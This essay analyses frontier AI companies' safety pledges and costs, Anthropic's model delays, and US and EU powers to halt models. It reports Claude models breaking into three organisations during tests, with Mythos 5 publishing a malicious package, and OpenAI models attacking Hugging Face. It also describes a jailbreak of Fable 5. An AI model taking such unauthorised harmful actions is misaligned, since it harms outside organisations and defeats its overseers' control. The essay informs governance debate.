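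Any agreement would need outsiders to check that companies keep to it. In mid-November OpenAI gave four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to some of its internal models, data and monitoring systems. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

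The limits that Pachocki, Altman and Brockman propose would apply to the next models, so products already on sale could keep earning money. An agreed limit might even help a company with large operating losses, because the company could delay some of its spending on more powerful models without losing customers to a competitor that had trained one. That would work only if every serious competitor joined and complied.

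## Anthropic: the dropped pledge to pause, the stock-market listing and the delay of November 2026

The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 would bind every developer at once, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had once promised to pause on its own. The first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not yet apply the safeguards they required. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It went public in November, and eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next frontier model.

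### The pledge and its replacement

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of planned safety work, but whether it will hold back an unsafe model now depends on its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of the policy on the forum LessWrong, describes how the conditions work:

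- If Anthropic is in the lead, it commits itself to safety even at the price of delay.
- If competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic plans at least to match them. If it makes a considerable effort and fails, it will not let that hold it up.
- If competitors press on without such measures, Anthropic will keep pace with them, even if that means releasing a model that may be unsafe.

The same critic objects that the policy contains no gate, meaning no test that a model must pass before Anthropic may release it.

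Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave the same reason for dropping the pledge. This is the coordination problem that Katja Grace described. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model six weeks later, a pause by Anthropic would remove six weeks of risk, and Anthropic would lose customers in the meantime.

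The LessWrong critic answers that Anthropic has taken back its promise not to release potentially unsafe models, and that the remaining commitment lasts only until the company changes its mind again. The condition about being in the lead, which Anthropic itself judges, also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest. Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months do not count as a significant lead, the policy will hardly ever require Anthropic to pause.

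Amodei's account of how Anthropic influences other companies gives another reason to regret the change. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because employees, customers and journalists reward them. When a recruit accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competitors might have felt pressure to copy a firm promise to pause, but a promise that depends on what they do puts much less pressure on anybody.

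### Break-ins during Anthropic's own tests

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and involved three models: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one for internal use. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The tests dated back to April, Anadolu reports, so a break-in could go undiscovered for months.

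Anthropic said in August that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Then, on 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both steps concerned testing and training, so they did not interrupt any sales. Like OpenAI's pauses, they applied where the known danger was, since the break-ins had happened in tests.

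### What the share prospectus reveals about costs

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must tell investors in a prospectus how it earns and spends money and what could go wrong. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June. It published the prospectus on 26 October with many blanks and filled in most of them, including third-quarter results, on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

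Most of Anthropic's costs come from computing, and serving customers accounts for only a small part of that computing. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion. After paying for customer service, partners' fees and marketing, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 2 cents a year earlier.

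This has made a deployed model far more valuable to the company. A developer that keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue gives up money that pays for most of its research when it refuses requests, whereas one that barely covers the cost of each request loses little.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter went through the prospectus in detail. That is about $1.3 billion a week, and Anthropic would lose nearly all of it if it stopped serving customers. At its first-half margins, the company would be $850 million to $1.05 billion a week worse off, depending on whether it still had to pay for the idle computers.

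Anthropic could not avoid much of that cost soon, because it has reserved computing capacity years ahead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the terms of several of its agreements with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. Anthropic agreed to pay a total of about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expected in December 2026. If it then stopped all service for four weeks, it would lose about $5.2 billion in revenue at the third-quarter rate and still owe SpaceXAI the monthly $3.1 billion.

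Those agreements may be among the easier ones to leave. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, describes the arrangements with Musk's company as largely cancellable with 90 days' notice. If that still holds, Anthropic would owe roughly $9.3 billion after giving notice, rather than the full sum of up to $120.5 billion.

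The commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are firmer. Anthropic must spend at least $111.1 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $31.4 billion with Microsoft by May 2033. If it uses less than it agreed to buy from Google, it must pay the difference, and similar terms apply to Amazon. Spread evenly over the length of the contracts, the three commitments come to about $2.6 billion a month, whether or not Claude is running.

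Anthropic's long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030 (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest computing deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, so it would have to grow by more than half just to equal those payments. The company is counting on growth, which a long interruption to sales or to new models would put at risk.

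Anthropic could survive a short interruption to its service. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Bloomberg put its third-quarter adjusted operating margin at 11%, which implies costs of about $1.15 billion a week. At that rate its reserves would have covered two years of costs without any revenue, though its payments for new computers will soon be much larger. In the decision rule, the profit *B* from one more week of service is enormous for Anthropic, but it could afford to lose that profit for a few weeks if it judged the risk high enough.

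### Stopping, restricting and delaying

Delaying an unfinished model costs a developer much less than switching off a finished one, because customers keep paying for the models they already use. The developer loses only the revenue the new model would have added.

Anthropic's growth gives a rough ceiling for that loss. Revenue rose by 45% between the second and third quarters, or about 19% every six weeks. If all of this growth came from new models, and a six-week delay set all later growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than it would otherwise have been. The true figure is probably lower, since businesses also find new uses for models they already have.

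Another possible step is to cut off customers who break Anthropic's terms of service. In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that these customers provided between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue. According to Mint, they probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. The table applies all three percentages to third-quarter revenue.

| Step | Revenue lost per week |
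|---|---|
| Stop all service | $1.3 billion |
| Cut off every customer who breaks the terms | $65 million to $90 million |
| Delay the next model by six weeks, if all growth comes from new models | up to about $200 million, starting when the model would have come out |

Cutting off the accounts that break the rules would cost the company far less than a shutdown, but it first has to identify them. That is harder than estimating the share of revenue that comes from violations.

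A delay can do lasting damage if customers switch to a competitor and don't return. Losing 5% of its business permanently would cost Anthropic about $3.4 billion a year. The company's revenue growth had recently slowed, from roughly 140% between the first and second quarters to 45% between the second and third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' disappointment with several Claude models while OpenAI was releasing better ones, though he mentions claims that business is seasonally weak in the third quarter. Some slowing was inevitable after such a rise, so these figures don't show how much Anthropic lost by falling behind.

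As at OpenAI, a delay might let Anthropic use computers freed from training to serve customers, a benefit that a shutdown lacks. Anthropic told investors that it runs all its computing as one shared resource and that customers want more than it can supply, but it does not disclose how it divides capacity between training and serving customers. Moving even part of a training run's capacity to customers would reduce the short-term cost of the delay, and might even cover it.

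### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

The prospectus lists 88 risks over 93 pages, according to Mint. In the first, Anthropic admits that its models have acted in unintended ways, including taking harmful actions that no one told them to take, and may do so again. It cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. It also warns that AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse them or give them too much autonomy.

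Lawyers add such warnings partly to protect a company from shareholders who later complain that it didn't warn them, so a long list is weak evidence of how worried the managers are. Mowshowitz finds the document reassuring in tone. He thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that it mentions extinction only briefly.

Anthropic has warned about safety risks, but it also told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company's central plan is to have its models help build better models, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also concludes that it does not intend to slow frontier AI development on its own. It wants the rest of the industry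 to join it in measures other than letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

Anthropic disclosed in the risk factors that it had "recently" delayed the pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model from theft. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The disclosure attracted little notice in October but became international news five weeks later.

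### What Anthropic delayed and what it went on selling

In an essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that pretraining of the next model would begin in January 2027 instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted the time to improve alignment and to secure the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his condition for extending it: "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

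Amodei announced both a delay in training and a pause in some releases, which led to conflicting news reports about whether Anthropic had paused a release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a delay in training, despite the headline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* separates the training delay from a decision to put off the general release of some frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also reports that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards were too weak.

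Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, confirms that customers could still use all of Anthropic's existing products despite the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading.

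The postponed releases probably cost more in the short term than the postponed training, because a finished model could have begun to earn money at once. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models both inside the company and to customers. In October he had made a similar claim about an earlier decision, saying that Anthropic had held back Mythos for four months (Constantin 2026, in *I take responsibility*), from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead over its competitors. If that is accurate, it is stronger evidence of restraint than the six-week delay, since Anthropic had the model and chose not to sell it widely. The estimate of the loss is Amodei's own, and he was defending his record at the time.

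Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees in recent months, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A hundred people are only about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees, but they came from the teams that make its models more capable, so those teams lost a larger share of their staff. Business Today reports that Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

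Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are close together and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. METR, which had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six weeks would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did the year before. Some progress continued during the delay, however, because smaller research projects went on and the company could keep improving its existing models.

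Outsiders can do little to verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, as Tech Trenches notes, and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. The blog's writer nevertheless believes that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The early disclosure also means that Anthropic decided on the delay before it had public shareholders, so the decision is weak evidence of how the company will behave now that it has them. Better evidence will come in January if the safety work is unfinished and Anthropic has to weigh another postponement against investors' expectations.

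By Amodei's account, Anthropic's lead was small, so version 3.0 of the policy may not have required the delay. If it did not, the company did more than its rules required, but those rules would not have stopped it from starting in November.

### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. This gives human researchers some time to study the new model before it starts to influence its successors. During the wait, employees can use the model for security and safety research if Anthropic has approved it for internal use (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)).

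Amodei presents this as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. He wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own trial lasts only a sixth to a quarter as long. This may be because a company that waited 90 days alone could fall a whole model generation behind. Even the shorter wait has a drawback for Anthropic, since METR's researchers believed that help from AI was a large part of why the company was developing models faster.

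The exemption for safety research could weaken the rule. If an engineer used the new model to find errors in a training program, the next model might be both safer and more capable, and Anthropic would decide whether that use counted as safety research. Evaluators working inside the company could review such cases. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks such evaluators have not received the full access developers promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

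Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz also objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would recognise this. The promise covers a different situation from the 2023 pledge, because a developer can believe that safe AI is possible in general and still lack the safeguards for the model it is about to release.

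### The listing and the share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised $81 billion, more than any previous initial public offering. The company's valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day but soon fell to about $1.3 trillion. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, the shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45.

The day's trading is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because several other things happened at once. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. Unconfirmed rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption, which might have impressed some investors. The delay was already in the prospectus. The essay also contained good commercial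 news, because Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it had bought from other companies. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, which sell business software, fell during the day.

The rise suggests that investors did not see the six-week delay as a serious loss, but it does not show how they would react if Anthropic withdrew a model that was earning billions.

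Shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to put profit first. Its seven founders together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and four of them are enough to decide an ordinary question. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is entitled to choose a majority of the board, although the founders and employees can overrule it together. Commercial pressure can still reach the people in charge. They own a great deal of stock, they pay employees partly in shares, and they may have to raise more money to meet the computing contracts. (Barron's figures, carried by Mint, had each founder planning to sell $250 million of shares in the offering. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their holdings.)

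On 24 November, five days after the listing, Axios reported that people inside Anthropic feared profit would win out over safety. This is evidence of what staff who know the company well expected, but it does not identify a decision in which profit had already won. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, where Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned over safety, spoke to them. A few days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, some of them because they thought it was pushing the whole industry towards recursive self-improvement.

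In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic tried to put "prudence over profit". In November he added that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though this hurts the company, sometimes does not, and in other cases has little choice because of its circumstances.

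### Whether the calls for rules protect incumbents

Amodei's proposals would also restrain his competitors, and critics suspect that this is the purpose of the proposals. Trent (2026) argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", and that warnings of extinction serve as marketing for Anthropic. The technology investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences.

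The charge rests on a real economic mechanism. A rule that costs a leading company money can still benefit it by keeping smaller competitors out of the market. If risk reports, audits and security checks cost every developer $50 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them. A newcomer with sales of $100 million would spend half of its revenue, and might never enter the market.

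Amodei would limit the rules to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small firms. A well-funded newcomer would still bear the full cost as it caught up with the leaders. The waiting period, however, would put whichever company is ahead at a disadvantage. If Anthropic had to wait 90 days before using a much better model to build its successor, a competitor three months behind could use that time to catch up. Someone who wanted only to protect Anthropic's position would be unlikely to propose such a wait, unless they expected Anthropic to be behind.

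He also opposes weakening companies' existing liability for careless harm, and he does not want compliance with an AI law to shield a developer from lawsuits. An incumbent looking for protection would normally ask for that shield. Under the decision rule, he would leave *s* where the courts put it and add direct limits on what developers may do. He responded to the suggestion that AI companies could simply behave well without new laws by saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

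In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replies to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The DMV comparison is less damning than Sacks intended, because California's DMV took Cruise's driverless taxis off the road after the company's executives had decided to keep them running.

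## Government power to stop a deployed model: the orders against Claude in 2026 and the laws

No American law requires a permit for a frontier AI model, so the government cannot stop one by suspending a permit, as California did with Cruise's driverless taxis. When the federal government acted against Claude twice in 2026, it used laws written for other purposes. In March the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier under procurement law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two new models, and Anthropic responded by turning them off for everyone.

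### A quarrel over terms of use

Anthropic announced a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model on classified military networks. The company prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful use" of Claude without these limits, and Anthropic refused.

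On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and allowed six months for the transition, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove all Anthropic products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

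The dispute was over who decides what the military may do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on the model and feared that it would refuse orders, so the case is not evidence of how a government would respond to a system that behaved unsafely. But it shows what a large customer goes through when it has to give up a system its staff rely on.

### What it took to replace Claude

The military was using Claude in its operations against Iran when the order came. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin phasing Claude out (Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals?*). Two weeks after the designation, sources told Reuters that Claude was still in use (Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026).

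Replacing Claude was slow for several reasons. Any replacement needed new security approval for military networks, which Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained workflows that its developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch or prepared to return to Claude once the dispute was over. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

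The Pentagon also left itself a way to keep using Claude for longer. According to Financial Express, an internal memo allowed exemptions for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative, if senior leaders approved a plan to reduce the risk. The memo prioritised removing Claude from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

The 180 days ran out around the beginning of September. On 11 September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It later announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). If that is accurate, the removal took somewhat longer than the order allowed but much less time than Saunders had expected.

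The order created extra work for users, who had little say in it, but not for the people who gave it. This made the order easier to issue and enforce than if the decision had depended on the users. The Pentagon could also turn to OpenAI and xAI, which had both signed agreements with it.

Anthropic had little direct income at stake. At its third-quarter rate, it earns $200 million in just over a day. It told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026, presumably because contractors might drop Claude too. But its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion by the time of the appeal ruling. A company more dependent on the military would have lost far more money by holding out.

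### Two laws and two rulings

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August a federal judge in California set one aside. The law behind it requires an "adversary" who might engage in sabotage or subversion, and the judge found that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not qualify. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

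On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The law in that case covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. It had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions it disliked.

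The ruling gives suppliers a reason to build in fewer safeguards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after deployment. The majority still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A developer must be able to change a faulty model to repair or restrict it, but on this reading that ability counts as a risk to the customer. National Law Review suggests that the reasoning could also apply to ordinary software firms that send updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

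On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

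### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received an order signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order required an export licence for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, to use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner within the country as an export.

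The order restricted who could use the models but did not require a general shutdown. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

Export controls are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access. The Commerce Department could use export controls within days of the launch, but they were designed to keep technology from foreigners and included no process for judging whether a product was safe to sell.

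The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. CNN identified Amazon as the partner that had reported it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that the technique involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

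That account came from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the model, and the government did not publish its evidence. But Anthropic made a reasonable point about the standard for withdrawing a model. It had told customers at launch that no safeguard stops every jailbreak, and it argued that no developer could release a frontier model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw it. The argument would be much weaker against a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyberattacks, but Anthropic said nobody had found one.

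Customers whose software used Fable 5 began to get error messages, and the developer site devtake advised them to switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, which the order did not cover (devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*). The loss was small for ordinary office tasks, since Opus 4.8 does nearly as well as Fable 5 in the tests by Styles and Miller, at about half the cost. On the harder freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, Opus 4.8 succeeded about half as often as Fable 5. The models had also been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on them. devtake advised businesses to keep a second supplier's model tested and ready.

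NDTV Profit calls the suspension commercially costly but gives no figure. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic's total revenue over 18 days would be about $2.3 billion. Its loss must have been well below that, because its other models stayed on sale and many customers could switch to them.

The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, it withdrew them for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, but Mythos 5 still went only to vetted American organisations.

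Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but neither side disclosed what had changed. Anthropic may have repaired the weakness, or officials may have decided it had never been serious. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they can learn little from the episode about whether the suspension made anyone safer.

The episode showed that a government can remove a frontier model from worldwide use within hours if the developer runs every copy and complies. It also made other companies more cautious. OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. CNA reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

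### California's vetoed shutdown duty

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to prepare for a shutdown. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether a sudden one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

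The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered versions of those models modified with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off a customer's training or use of a model.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Opponents argued that it would drive developers out of California, burden open research and punish companies for what other people did with their models. An early draft worried people who publish their models, because nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. Legislators later limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. Anthropic at first asked for changes and later wrote that the benefits of the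 amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for risky purposes. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". This objection is about which models the bill covered and gives no reason against requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down.

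In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the Fable 5 order, Dario Amodei defended the lighter laws that came instead. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. This criticism applies less to the shutdown duty than to most rules, because a developer can prepare to stop a model without knowing what will go wrong.

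### What current law allows

The table compares the vetoed bill with the rules that exist and with Amodei's proposal of November 2026.

| Measure | Power over a model already in use | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Developer must be able to stop the copies it controls | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | Power available since 2 August 2026 |
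| California's SB 53 | No general power to block it | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No general power to block it | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Amodei classes it as a transparency law | Passed in 2026 |
| White House accord | None | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
| Amodei's proposal | Government could block release and internal use | No law yet |

The European Union has the broadest power of any government in the table. Under its AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. If it finds a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,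 whichever is higher.

A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue, so on its own it might not deter a company with a very profitable model. As far as is known, the Commission has not used its power to restrict a general-purpose model. Its investigation of Grok is under a different law, which regulates large online platforms.

The Act also helps the Commission learn of problems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July attack on Hugging Face, and contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. But a withdrawal ordered by the Commission would apply only to the European market, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere.

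American state laws mainly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that amount about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the deployment of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

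State officials can still sue under general consumer protection or product safety laws, as several have done over ChatGPT. A court can order a company to change or stop a product, but a case may take years, and the state has to prove much more than the Commerce Department did in June.

At the federal level, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. If an auditor found a dangerous fault and reported it to the board, the company would still decide for itself whether to keep selling the model.

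### Amodei's proposed power to block models

In June Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

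OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. Under that plan, the evaluator could not block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The two plans would lead to different results if tests found a serious danger in a model that would sell well, because under OpenAI's plan the developer could still release it.

Amodei's November proposal would extend the government's power to training and internal use. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or letting employees use it, and the government could stop either step, or a commercial release, through a defined administrative process (Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026)). He also suggested blocking models that reach certain capability levels "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to the Associated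 Press.

The extension to internal use matters because a research model that OpenAI never sold carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator with power only over commercial releases could not have stopped it. Internal use is also harder for outsiders to see, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators working inside the companies.

He would have federal law set only a minimum and let states pass stricter laws, which Mowshowitz notes with approval. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That may help such a bill, though Trump could veto it.

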